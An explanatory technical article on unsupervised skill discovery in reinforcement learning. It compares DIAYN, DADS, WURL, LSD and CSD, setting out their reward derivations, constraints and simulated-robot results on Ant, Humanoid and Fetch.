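# Skill discovery that rewards distance travelled: LSD, CSD, METRA and whether they create an unbounded drive

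## Learning skills without a task, and why early methods barely moved

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a range of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward over an episode. The reward normally measures performance on a task, such as metres run or points scored. Skill discovery has no task reward, so the training algorithm has to supply its own, and the choice of reward largely determines what the agent learns.

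An early and popular approach rewarded behaviours for being distinguishable from one another, but it often produced robots that stood still in different poses. Since 2022, a family of methods (mainly LSD, CSD and METRA) has instead rewarded distance travelled, which gets the robots to move. Because this reward grows with distance, it raises the question of whether it amounts to an open-ended drive to reach distant and controllable states.

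### Skills and commands

Many of the experiments use Ant, a four-legged body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its state is a list of numbers that includes the torso's position and orientation and the angles of the leg joints. Its action is a list of torques, one per joint. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner that can only go forwards or backwards, and Humanoid is a two-legged figure that falls over easily.

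To get Ant to walk to a door, someone would normally write a reward function for that task. *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced LSD, points out that a person has to define and tune every such function by hand, which scales badly when there are many tasks. In skill discovery, most of the learning happens before the agent is given a task. In the usual scheme, which *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) sets out, the agent first interacts with an environment that returns no reward. Training later adds a task reward and adapts one of the existing behaviours to it.

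*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) presented a method called DIAYN, and later methods mostly kept its set-up. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random command z and holds it fixed until the episode ends. The command may be a label, such as one of twenty, or a short vector of real numbers. A single neural network, the skill-conditioned policy π(a|s,z), takes the current state s and the command z and gives a probability for each action a. A skill is this network's behaviour under one value of z.

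Nothing so far makes the network use the command z. If it ignored z, the agent would behave the same way for all twenty commands. The intrinsic reward, a reward that the training algorithm computes itself, has to make the agent's behaviour depend on z.

### The DIAYN bound

DIAYN does this with mutual information. The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain an observer is about the command before seeing anything; with N equally likely commands it equals log N. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen a state that the agent visited. Mutual information is the difference:

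I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

Here E averages over commands and the states the agent visits under them. The value is zero if every skill visits the same states equally often, and reaches its maximum, H(Z), if the command can be identified from any single visited state. Eysenbach and colleagues also interpret the quantity as a form of empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choices influence what happens next.

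The awkward part is p(z|s), the true probability of each command given a state. It depends on everything the policy does, and for a robot nobody can compute it exactly. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to guess the command from the state. For any such q,

E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

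I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The gap equals the discriminator's average mismatch, so a more accurate discriminator gives a tighter bound. The reward at each step is the expression inside the brackets, r = log q(z|s) − log p(z). Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to identify the command z from the states in recent episodes, and the policy learns to visit states that make the command easy to identify.

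With two equally likely commands, a discriminator at chance gives the right command probability 0.5, so the reward is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0. The reward rises to 0.59 at probability 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.99. The maximum reward per step is log 2, about 0.69, at probability 1.

*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, which maximizes the mutual information I(s';z|s) = H(s'|s) − H(s'|s,z), where s' is the next state. DADS trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and the skill, instead of predicting the skill from the state. A step earns a high reward if the model gives it high probability under the skill being used and low probability under other skills. The purpose was to make each skill's outcome predictable, so that a planner could string skills together to reach a goal without further training.

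### Why the objective ignores distance

None of these formulas contains a distance. As a consequence, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) state in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f. Anyone who knows f(s) can recover s, so both reveal the same amount about the command, which is all that mutual information measures. Multiplying every coordinate by a hundred therefore leaves the score unchanged.

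Imagine an agent on a line with two equally likely skills, one ending at −0.1 and the other at +0.1. The skill can be identified from the endpoint with certainty, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information is log 2. If the skills instead end at −10 and +10, the mutual information is still log 2, so the agent gets no extra reward for travelling a hundred times as far.

A little noise barely changes this. If each endpoint scatters around its target with a standard deviation of 0.02, the near pair lies five standard deviations either side of zero. An observer who guesses the skill from the endpoint's sign is then wrong about three times in ten million. The mutual information is less than 0.00001 below log 2, and the agent could gain no more than that difference by moving out to ±10.

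The distance between skills affects the mutual information only while the skills overlap. *Wasserstein Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two skills whose states fill two discs of radius r. As the centres move apart, the mutual information rises until the discs no longer overlap, at a separation of 2r, and then stays constant.

The version that DADS uses looks at first like an escape, because an entropy of states is larger when the states are widely scattered. But stretching n coordinates by a factor c adds n log c to the entropy of the states, and adds the same n log c to the entropy that remains once the command is known. The difference does not change. (In practice, as Park and colleagues grant, estimating the state entropy explicitly does help to diversify trajectories.)

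Vector-valued commands have the same problem. If the discriminator is a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and unit variance, the reward becomes −½‖z − μ(s)‖² plus a constant, which penalizes the squared error of the discriminator's guess. An Ant that keeps its feet in place and bends its legs by amounts that encode z can bring the error close to zero, since μ only needs the joint angles to recover z.

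Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. They added a bonus for acting randomly within each skill, reasoning that a skill with random actions must stay well away from the others to avoid straying into states where the discriminator cannot tell them apart. They also proved that, on a small grid, two skills that each roam evenly over half the cells reach log 2, the optimum of the objective without the bonus. But two skills that each stay in one of two neighbouring border cells by pressing into the wall would also reach that optimum. Any preference for spreading out therefore has to come from the bonus, and on a robot with many joints, random torques can produce a lot of jitter and little travel.

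### The measured collapse

Invariance means that standing and walking score equally well, but it doesn't determine which one training produces. Park, Choi and colleagues argue that training converges on whichever optimum is easiest to reach, usually a static pose. They tested this by rerunning the older methods for the LSD paper.

On Ant, with two-dimensional commands and episodes of 200 steps, DIAYN learned to take various postures on the spot. It did not learn to walk even with five-dimensional commands, and DADS did no better without help. On both HalfCheetah and Ant, the distance between the initial and final states of an episode, measured after rescaling the state coordinates to comparable units, was smaller under DIAYN and DADS than under a policy that applied random torques to the joints. The proposed explanation is that predictable, static trajectories make the command easier to recover,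 so training removes even accidental movement. A hurdle-jumping test with HalfCheetah is consistent with this, since skills from DIAYN and DADS scored worse after two million training episodes than after half a million.

LSD maximizes start-to-end change, so its lead on that measure proves little. The random policy is a fairer baseline because it doesn't maximize anything.

The skills in the original papers moved more, though. Eysenbach and colleagues reported HalfCheetah skills that ran forwards and backwards at various speeds, and Ant skills that walked in curves, though none in a straight line. Sharma and colleagues showed DADS skills on Ant learned from the full state, and found their paths less erratic than DIAYN's. DIAYN originally used discrete labels and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, while the rerun on Ant used continuous commands, rescaled states and much shorter episodes. Collapse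 looks like a strong tendency rather than a guaranteed result of the objective, and its severity seems to depend on such details of the set-up.

Other groups found the same tendency in simpler environments, where it is easier to see. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) tested VIC, a forerunner of DIAYN whose discriminator uses a skill's start and end states. The agent started in one of four connected rooms and had 40 steps per skill, enough to reach the diagonally opposite room. VIC's four skills went to the corners of the starting room. With a reward for distance from the start, the agent went deep into the two adjoining rooms. Adding more skills does not solve the problem. In the tree-shaped mazes of *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), DIAYN and DADS divided the same narrow area among more skills.

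### Early remedies and their cost

The simplest fix is to hide most of the state from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues replaced q(z|s) with q(z|f(s)), where f(s) might be the robot's centre of mass. The discriminator then can't use leg positions, so the agent has to change its location for the discriminator to recognize its skill. This became known as the x-y prior, because for Ant the discriminator sees only the x and y coordinates. Sharma and colleagues found that DIAYN needed this prior to learn a competitive set of navigation skills.

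The x-y prior works because a person has chosen, for each robot, which coordinates matter. The algorithm then misses skills such as flipping over or turning on the spot, because they don't change x or y. The prior also doesn't fix the objective, since mutual information within the x-y plane still doesn't depend on scale. In the LSD paper's Ant experiments, DIAYN and DADS did travel with the prior, but not as far as LSD did without it.

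Another remedy adds a bonus for exploration. The EDL method first trains an agent to visit as many different states as possible, then compresses those states into commands and learns skills from them. APS rewards the agent for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours among the states already seen. Park and colleagues tested bonuses of this kind for the LSD paper and found that they were not enough to produce large and consistent movement.

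Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that this happens because such bonuses reward covering the whole environment, and a robot with many joints can try a practically endless number of new joint configurations without going anywhere. Exploration can also prevent distinct skills from forming. In a maze comparison in *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024), the entropy-driven method CIC covered the most ground, but its skills could not be told apart, which makes them of little use to a planner.

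### WURL

In WURL, He and colleagues still aimed to make skills different but changed how they measured the difference. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. This distance is 0.2 when the two skills on the line end at ±0.1 and 20 when they end at ±10, so travelling further now increases the reward.

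WURL trains a separate network for each policy and rewards it according to the distance between the states it visits and those of the nearest other policy. The full distance is known only when an episode ends, so the algorithm works out how much each visited state contributed and spreads the reward over the steps. He and colleagues compared it with versions of DIAYN and DADS that also had a separate network for each skill. They report the mean Wasserstein distance between pairs of policies, and how often a trained classifier could identify the policy from its states:

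| Robot | Measure | WURL | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Distance | 39.2 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Identified | 98.1% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Ant | Distance | 8.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Ant | Identified | 98.9% | 98.5% | 79.3% |
| Humanoid | Distance | 557 | 280 | 421 |
| Humanoid | Identified | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The HalfCheetah rows show the same pattern as the two-skill example, at full scale. All three methods score close to the maximum on identification, but their distances differ by a factor of three. WURL was again the only method trained on the distance being measured, but it also did better on a test that none of the methods had trained for. In that test, a controller chose among ten pretrained policies to steer Ant through a series of goals worth 50 points each. It averaged 100 points with WURL's policies, 46 with those from DADS and 35 with those from DIAYN.

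The paper lists several drawbacks, including that someone has to choose the cost function for moving between states. The full state also mixes coordinates with different meanings, and the method cannot compare camera images directly. The number of distances to compute grows with the square of the number of policies. LSD, published the same year, went back to a single network with a command vector. It rewarded the agent for displacement in the commanded direction, under a constraint that ties the reward to real changes in state.

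## LSD: rewarding distance in the state's own coordinates

LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery) keeps DIAYN's set-up but uses a different reward. Park and colleagues obtained this reward by splitting an older mutual-information objective into parts and replacing one of them with a constraint that ties the reward to distance.

### Direction and length

They started from VIC, whose discriminator guesses z from an episode's first and last states, s₀ and s_T. As with DIAYN's vector-valued commands, this amounts to maximizing −½E‖z − μ(s₀, s_T)‖² plus a constant, where μ(s₀, s_T) is the mean of the guess. Park and colleagues then chose a particular form for the mean, φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). Here φ is the encoder, a neural network that maps each state to a point in a latent space with as many dimensions as z. A command now corresponds to a displacement in that space. Write Δ for φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) and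 expand the square:

−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The last term depends only on how the program draws commands, so training cannot change its average. The dot product Δ·z measures how far the latent displacement goes in the commanded direction, and the term −½‖Δ‖² penalizes its length. Their sum is largest when Δ = z. For a command of length 1.25, the best latent displacement therefore also has length 1.25, wherever the robot ends up. Nothing fixes the scale of φ, so the encoder can map a slight bend of a leg to a latent displacement of the right length.

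LSD drops the restraint on length and keeps E[Δ·z]. On its own, this term would be even easier to increase with almost no movement. Multiplying φ by a million multiplies the objective by a million, so training could raise it without limit while the robot only twitched a joint.

### The Lipschitz constraint

LSD closes that route by requiring, for every pair of states x and y,

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

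The right-hand side is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers that describe the states. Two states can therefore lie no farther apart in latent space than they do in their own coordinates. Applied to the first and last states of an episode, the constraint gives

Δ·z ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖z‖ ≤ ‖s_T − s₀‖ ‖z‖

The encoder can make both inequalities tight by pointing Δ along z and giving it the full length the constraint allows. After that, the objective can grow only if the agent ends the episode farther from where it began.

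The agent is again on a line, starting at 0, with two equally likely skills whose commands are −1 and +1. The encoder φ(s) = s only just satisfies the constraint, and no permitted encoder gives a higher reward. Each skill earns 0.1 per episode if the two end at −0.1 and +0.1, and 10 if they end at −10 and +10. The mutual information was log 2 for both pairs.

### A reward for every step

So far the agent would have to wait until the end of the episode for its reward. But the latent displacement over a whole episode is the sum of the displacements over its steps:

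φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) = [φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + [φ(s_T) − φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) LSD can therefore pay the agent at each step from s to s':

r = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

All the distance-maximizing methods share this displacement reward, which measures net progress rather than the length of the path. An agent that walks ten metres out and ten metres back gets a total reward of zero, because the reward for the return journey cancels the reward for the outward one.

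In practice, the learning algorithm discounts later rewards, by 1% per step in the Ant runs, so the cancellation is not exact and early progress earns slightly more reward. Even without the discount, reaching the farthest destination in a fixed number of steps usually requires moving as fast as possible. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes this as a possible drawback, because users may not want a robot's skills to move through the state space that fast.

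### Training the two networks

Training alternates between the policy and the encoder. In each round on Ant, the program draws 20 commands, runs an episode of up to 200 steps with each, and collects the transitions. It uses the displacement reward to update the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that gives some extra credit for random actions. It then takes gradient steps on the encoder φ to increase the same reward on the collected data. A full run on Ant takes two million episodes.

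The two updates reinforce each other. If commands with a positive first component happen to make an untrained Ant drift slightly east, the encoder can increase the objective by making its first latent coordinate rise towards the east. The policy then gets more reward for going east under those commands, and as it learns to do so, the encoder has a stronger pattern to fit.

Nobody could check the constraint for every pair of states, so LSD builds it into the encoder with spectral normalization, which Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilize the training of image generators. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function never moves two inputs farther apart, but the matrix can multiply the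 distance between them by up to σ(W), its largest singular value. Spectral normalization divides W by σ(W), so a matrix that scales one direction by 4 and another by 2 will scale them by 1 and 0.5.

Stretch factors multiply from layer to layer, so if no layer stretches a distance by more than a factor of 1, neither does the whole network. This holds for all pairs of inputs, including states the agent has never visited. Computing σ(W) exactly at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch.

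The guarantee only sets an upper limit on latent distance. A normalized network may shrink distances more than necessary, and then the reward understates how far the agent went. Training favors long latent displacements, so it pushes the encoder toward the limit.

### Why the commands must average to zero

LSD also works with a fixed number N of separate skills. DIAYN would represent skill k by a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Under the displacement reward, such vectors can lead every skill to the same behaviour.

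If the agent ignores the command and always ends up in the same place, Δ is the same for all skills, and the average reward is Δ·z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the command vectors. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the agent on the line can reach +10 but a wall stops it at −2. If one skill goes each way, the rewards are at most 10 and 2, an average of 6. If both skills run to +10 and the encoder maps that movement to equal gains in both latent coordinates, each skill gets a reward of 10/√2, or about 7.1, so ignoring the command gives a higher average reward.

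Park and colleagues replaced the zeros with −1/(N−1) so that the vectors average to zero. For two skills, the vectors become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Two skills that run to the same place now earn 0 on average, while two that go to +10 and −2 earn up to 8.5. With N skills, the reward for skill k is the rise in latent coordinate k minus the average rise in the others. Vector-valued commands don't need this change because LSD draws them from a normal distribution centred on zero.

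In the LSD paper this looks like a practical fix. The METRA paper later gave it a theoretical basis by deriving the same kind of reward from a more general objective, in which z appears with its mean subtracted.

### Results on Ant and Humanoid

To measure coverage, Park and colleagues trained skills with two-dimensional commands, then ran 200 episodes with randomly drawn commands and counted how many 1×1 cells of the ground the robot touched. They averaged the counts over eight training runs. Ant learned to travel far in almost every direction, and Humanoid learned to walk or run in various directions. On both robots, LSD covered more cells than the other methods tested, including DIAYN, DADS, the exploration-based methods EDL and APS, and IBOL, which first trains a separate low-level controller to make remote states easier to reach.

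The comparison also included DIAYN and DADS with the x-y prior, which favours them here because it selects the coordinates this measure counts. In the Humanoid runs, LSD received a bonus of 0.03 per step for staying up, as did most of the other methods. Park and colleagues found that the size of the bonus made little difference.

LSD trains for something close to covering ground, so tests with goals are more informative about whether its skills are useful. In four such tests, two with a single goal and two with a series of goals, a second network learned to choose a command every 25 steps on Ant, or every 125 on Humanoid. It earned a reward only when the agent reached a target position. LSD's skills gave the highest reward in all four tests.

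An ablation study on Ant removed or replaced three parts of LSD, in all combinations, to see which ones matter. The first was the plain dot product with z, which the study replaced with DIAYN's squared error or with a dot product of vectors rescaled to length one. The second was the difference φ(s') − φ(s), which it replaced with the encoding of a single state or with φ(s' − s). The third was spectral normalization. Coverage fell drastically whenever any of the three was missing.

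DIAYN with spectral normalization has a Lipschitz constraint but still produced no large movements. Its squared error is smallest when the encoder's output equals z, so there is nothing to gain from a longer displacement. The constraint makes an agent travel only when the objective already favours long latent displacements, because those displacements then require matching movement.

### Sixteen skills for Ant

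With vector-valued commands, Ant learned almost nothing but locomotion. Giving the commands three, four or five dimensions instead of two did not change this, and some of the extra commands duplicated directions that others covered.

Sixteen separate skills turned out more varied:

| Type of skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| Walking or running | 5 |
| Rotating | 6 |
| Holding a pose | 3 |
| Flipping over | 2 |

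Park and colleagues attribute the variety of behaviours to the reward for discrete skills, which subtracts progress along the other skills' latent coordinates. Rotating and flipping change the coordinates for the torso's orientation, so they also count as distance. Reaching a pose can also earn reward if its joint angles are far from those of the starting posture.

With eight skills, HalfCheetah learned to run forward and backward in several postures, to roll and to hold poses. In the hurdle test, LSD improved with further training, while DIAYN and DADS got worse. LSD also scored highest when Ant had to turn to a given heading or match a given orientation in three dimensions.

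### Steering towards a goal

The encoder has a second use after training. Since the policy has learned to move in latent direction z, a user who wants the agent to go from its current state s to a goal state g can compute the direction between their encodings:

z = α (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

The constant α sets the length of the command to the average length seen in training, about 1.25 in two dimensions. The program recomputes z at every step until the agent reaches the goal. This method is zero-shot, meaning it needs no further training or planning. For Ant, the goal state is the current state with its x and y replaced by the target's. On the Ant task with a series of goals, this formula beat the trained network that chose commands for LSD's skills.

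DIAYN can choose commands similarly, by using its discriminator to find the command that best matches the goal state. That command refers to an absolute position, usually one the agent can reach from its normal starting point, while LSD's command refers to a direction from wherever the agent is.

Park and colleagues compared the two schemes on PointEnv, where the state is a position in the plane and each action changes each coordinate by up to one unit. Training episodes lasted 10 steps, but in the test the agent had 100 steps to reach a goal drawn from a square that extended a given range from the origin in each direction. The last column shows a version of DIAYN whose policy does not observe its position. It always started training episodes at the origin, while the others started from random positions within 10 units of the origin on each axis.

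| Goal range | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN, position hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

LSD reached 92% of the goals at range 80, although it cannot have seen a coordinate beyond 20 during training. When given four goals in a row, each up to 40 units away per axis, it reached an average of 3.85, compared with 0.43 for DIAYN and 0.57 for the version with hidden position.

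Part of DIAYN's problem seems to be that distant goals require commands longer than almost all of those used in training. At range 40, the commands it selected had an average length of 3.84, and only about six in ten thousand draws from the training distribution are longer than that. LSD avoids this because it can rescale any command to a length that was common in training.

PointEnv is a favourable case for LSD because its state contains only position, so Euclidean distance between states is exactly the distance that matters for the task. A robot's state also includes other variables, so the two distances need not match.

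### Which coordinates count as far

Ant's state has 29 coordinates, and Euclidean distance gives a unit of each the same weight. LSD concentrates on x and y because those two can keep growing. A leg joint can only swing back and forth, and it has to do so repeatedly for Ant to walk, so little can be inferred about the command from its angle at the end of an episode. Park and colleagues found that the trained encoder followed x and y and had almost no correlation with the leg joint angles.

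This outcome depends on the units used to record the state. Suppose a robot can travel 10 metres in an episode or turn its arm by 3 radians, and its command has a single dimension. If position is recorded in metres, travelling can produce up to 10 units of latent displacement and turning the arm only 3. If position is recorded in kilometres, travelling can produce only 0.01, so the same robot would do better to stay put and turn its arm.

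For the locomotion experiments, Park and colleagues rescaled each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random actions. The released code has a preset of these values for each of the three robots. Rescaling removes the arbitrary choice between metres and kilometres, but using random actions to set the scale is also a choice. A coordinate that barely changes under random actions gets a small standard deviation, so any later change in it counts as a long distance. The LSD paper acknowledges that its skills still depend on the shape of the region the agent can reach in these rescaled coordinates.

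The problem is clearest with Fetch, a simulated robot arm beside an object on a table. In the LSD paper, Fetch learned to push the object in many directions and to pick it up, but Park and colleagues had restricted skill discovery to the object's part of the state, as they did for the rival methods. The later CSD paper removed that restriction and found that LSD moved the arm around and left the object alone. The gripper and the object have positions in the same space, so moving the gripper ten centimetres earns as much reward as moving the object ten centimetres, and it is much easier.

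Rescaling the coordinates did not solve this. The CSD paper tested LSD with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation under random actions, and again with a running estimate of how much each coordinate changes per step. The arm did not learn to manipulate the object in either version. Even with the restriction to the object restored, LSD learned to pick it up in only three of eight runs. It mostly threw the object away instead, which also moves it a long way. In a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle, 16 LSD skills completed two tasks on average, compared with four for DIAYN.

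The same dependence can be useful to someone who knows which parts of the state matter. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) divides the state into named variables and gives LSD a separate encoder for each one. A skill is rewarded only for displacement in its target variables and is penalized for changing the others. Across LSD, VIC and DIAYN, this let agents reach about three times as many states with the same number of skills run in sequence. But the method needs a state already divided into meaningful variables, and its penalty makes explicit the choice of which changes matter, which ordinary LSD leaves to the units of measurement.

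### Camera images

A camera image has no such variables. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and Euclidean distance compares two images pixel by pixel. If a white square 10 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways on a black background, 100 pixels turn black and another 100 turn white. With black as 0 and white as 1, the distance between the two images is √200, about 14. The distance is still about 14 if the square moves 40 pixels, because it stops growing once the old and new positions no longer overlap, much as mutual information stopped growing once two skills no longer overlapped. A change of lighting that alters each of the 4,096 pixels by 0.25 produces a distance of 16, which is more than any movement of the square can produce.

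The LSD paper named images as a likely weakness, and the METRA experiments confirmed it. Park and colleagues used LSD to train a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone, with a colour gradient on the floor so that each agent could work out its location. Neither robot learned to travel, although LSD did learn locomotion from state coordinates on Ant and HalfCheetah in the same set of experiments.

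## CSD: counting hard-to-achieve changes as long distances

Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) was a response to LSD's failure on Fetch, where the arm ignored the object unless Park and colleagues limited skill discovery to the object's part of the state. CSD keeps the displacement reward but changes how the constraint measures distance. Changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce count as longer distances than changes they produce often.

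Early in training, the object rarely moves because most actions don't affect it. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, describe manipulation as switching between two modes. While the gripper touches nothing, the object's next position depends only on the object itself. During contact, it also depends on the robot's position and action. An untrained arm can change its own position from the first step, but it has to reach the object before it can move it.

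### Replacing the Euclidean distance

To make room for a new distance, Park and colleagues first wrote LSD's objective in a general form, which they called distance-maximizing skill discovery (DSD):

maximize E[(φ(s') − φ(s))·z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y

LSD is the case where d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖. In general, d can be any non-negative function of two states. It doesn't have to be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality, as a true distance would.

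Suppose that d(A, B) = 1 but d(B, A) = 4. The latent distance between A and B is the same in both directions and must respect both limits, so it can be at most 1. Now suppose that d(B, C) = 1 and d(A, C) = 5, each in both directions. B can be at most 1 from A and at most 1 from C, so A and C can be at most 2 apart, even though their own limit is 5.

Park and colleagues proved that this happens for every non-negative d. Let d_s(x, y) be the smaller of d(x, y) and d(y, x), and define

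d̃(x, y) = the infimum, over all paths x = s₀, s₁, …, s_t = y, of d_s(s₀, s₁) + … + d_s(s_t₋₁, s_t)

with d̃(x, x) = 0. This is the length of the cheapest route from x to y. An encoder that satisfies the constraint for d also satisfies it for d̃, because the latent distance from x to y can't exceed the sum of the latent distances along any route. The converse holds because the direct hop is itself a route, so d̃ is never larger than d. The function d̃ is a pseudometric: it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it may put two different states at distance zero.

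A state therefore counts as far away only if no chain of easy steps leads there. Park and colleagues consider this desirable because the agent can't earn a large reward for a supposedly difficult change that it could make in easy stages. Taking the smaller value of the two directions is less attractive when a change is hard to make but easy to undo. For example, the rule would count lifting a kettle as a short distance because dropping it is easy. For such cases, Park and colleagues suggest imposing the constraint in only one direction.

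The theorem also allows routes through pairs of states that no action connects. In *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a version that uses only routes an agent could follow. This version is closer to practice, because training can apply the constraint only to steps the agent has taken.

### Enforcing the constraint

Spectral normalization can't enforce a general d, since it limits latent distance only relative to Euclidean distance. CSD uses dual gradient descent, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0. The encoder maximizes

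E[(φ(s') − φ(s))·z + λ · min(ε, d(x, y) − ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖)]

and a separate update adjusts λ. If the encoder places states too far apart, the difference d(x, y) − ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ becomes negative, and λ rises until the penalty outweighs the extra reward. Once the encoder respects the limits, λ slowly falls.

The constant ε, set to one millionth, caps the credit for staying within the limit. Suppose one pair of states is 5 units inside its limit and another is 1 unit over. Without the cap, the average would be +2 and λ would fall despite the violation, but with the cap the average is about −0.5 and λ rises. CSD doesn't guarantee that the limit holds for states outside the sampled data, whereas LSD's spectral normalization enforces its limit for every input.

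### A distance learned from the agent's own steps

For d, CSD trains a network to predict the next state from the current one. The prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), which the network fits to steps taken by the current policy. The distance is

d(s, s') = (s' − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s' − μ(s))

Park and colleagues use a diagonal covariance, so the formula reduces to a sum over coordinates. Each term is the difference between the actual and predicted next value, divided by the predicted standard deviation and then squared. They present this sum as the negative log-likelihood of the step, up to constants, so less probable steps count as longer.

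Suppose a state has two coordinates, an arm angle and an object position, both measured in centimetres, with the angle expressed as how far it swings the gripper. Early in training, the gripper's movement per step has a standard deviation of 4 cm, while the object's is only 0.5 cm because the arm bumps it only occasionally. The model predicts a mean movement of zero for both. The table gives the distance CSD assigns to a 2 cm movement in each coordinate, early in training and after the agent has learned to push the object, when the object's standard deviation has risen to 2 cm.

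| Movement of 2 cm | LSD | CSD, early | CSD, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Object | 2 | 16 | 1 |

LSD always counts the two movements equally. CSD at first counts the object's movement as 64 times as long as the arm's, so the encoder can give it a much larger latent displacement. Later, CSD counts the same push as only four times as long as the arm's movement. The reward for pushing shrinks as the agent gets better at it, so the agent has more to gain from coordinates that still hardly change.

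The model's predictions widen as the agent masters its skills, because the model receives neither the command z nor the action as input. Each skill may push the object in its own direction with great precision, but across skills the data show the object sometimes going left and sometimes right from the same starting state, so the model predicts a large spread.

For stability, Park and colleagues' implementation also divides the variances at each state by their geometric mean, which preserves their ratios but changes their sizes. In the example, the object's distance falls from 32 to 8, while the arm's rises from 0.5 to 2. Learning to control one coordinate therefore lengthens the distances along the others.

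The formula divides each change by its usual size, so the choice of units no longer matters. Recording the object's position in metres instead of centimetres shrinks both the change and the standard deviation by a factor of 100. Park and colleagues rescaled the state for their locomotion runs to treat all methods alike, but found that CSD could also learn locomotion without rescaling.

Because CSD squares the movement in each step, it can reward a fast push more than a slow one that ends in the same place. Early on, moving the object 2 cm in one step counts as a distance of 16, while four steps of 0.5 cm count as 1 each, or 4 in total. Park and colleagues acknowledge that CSD may miss slow skills. If the same movement were divided into ever finer steps, the total would approach zero, so the distance between two states also depends on how far the agent can move something in one simulator step.

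Each round of training collects new episodes, updates the model of next states, then updates φ, λ and the policy. For the manipulation tasks, policy training began only after 4,000 rounds, once the model had settled. The agent also took a random action 30% of the time, so the arm could hit objects by chance before any skill involved touching them.

### Fetch

Park and colleagues tested CSD, LSD, DIAYN and DADS on three Fetch tasks, giving each method the full state. In FetchPush the arm can push an object, in FetchSlide the table is slippery, and in FetchPickAndPlace a two-fingered gripper can lift the object. Each run lasted 80,000 episodes of 50 steps, and they repeated every experiment eight times.

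Only CSD learned to move the object in many directions on all three tasks. It also had the highest coverage, measured as the number of squares 0.1 units wide that the object entered. CSD's skills also did best in a further test, in which a second network chose a skill every 10 steps and earned a reward when the object reached a target. An agent trained directly on the target reward, without skills, solved only the sliding task, even with four times as long to learn.

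The older methods did better when Park and colleagues gave them only the object's coordinates. Even then, the best of them roughly matched CSD with the full state. CSD also improved with the restricted state, and it learned to pick up the object in all eight runs, compared with three for LSD.

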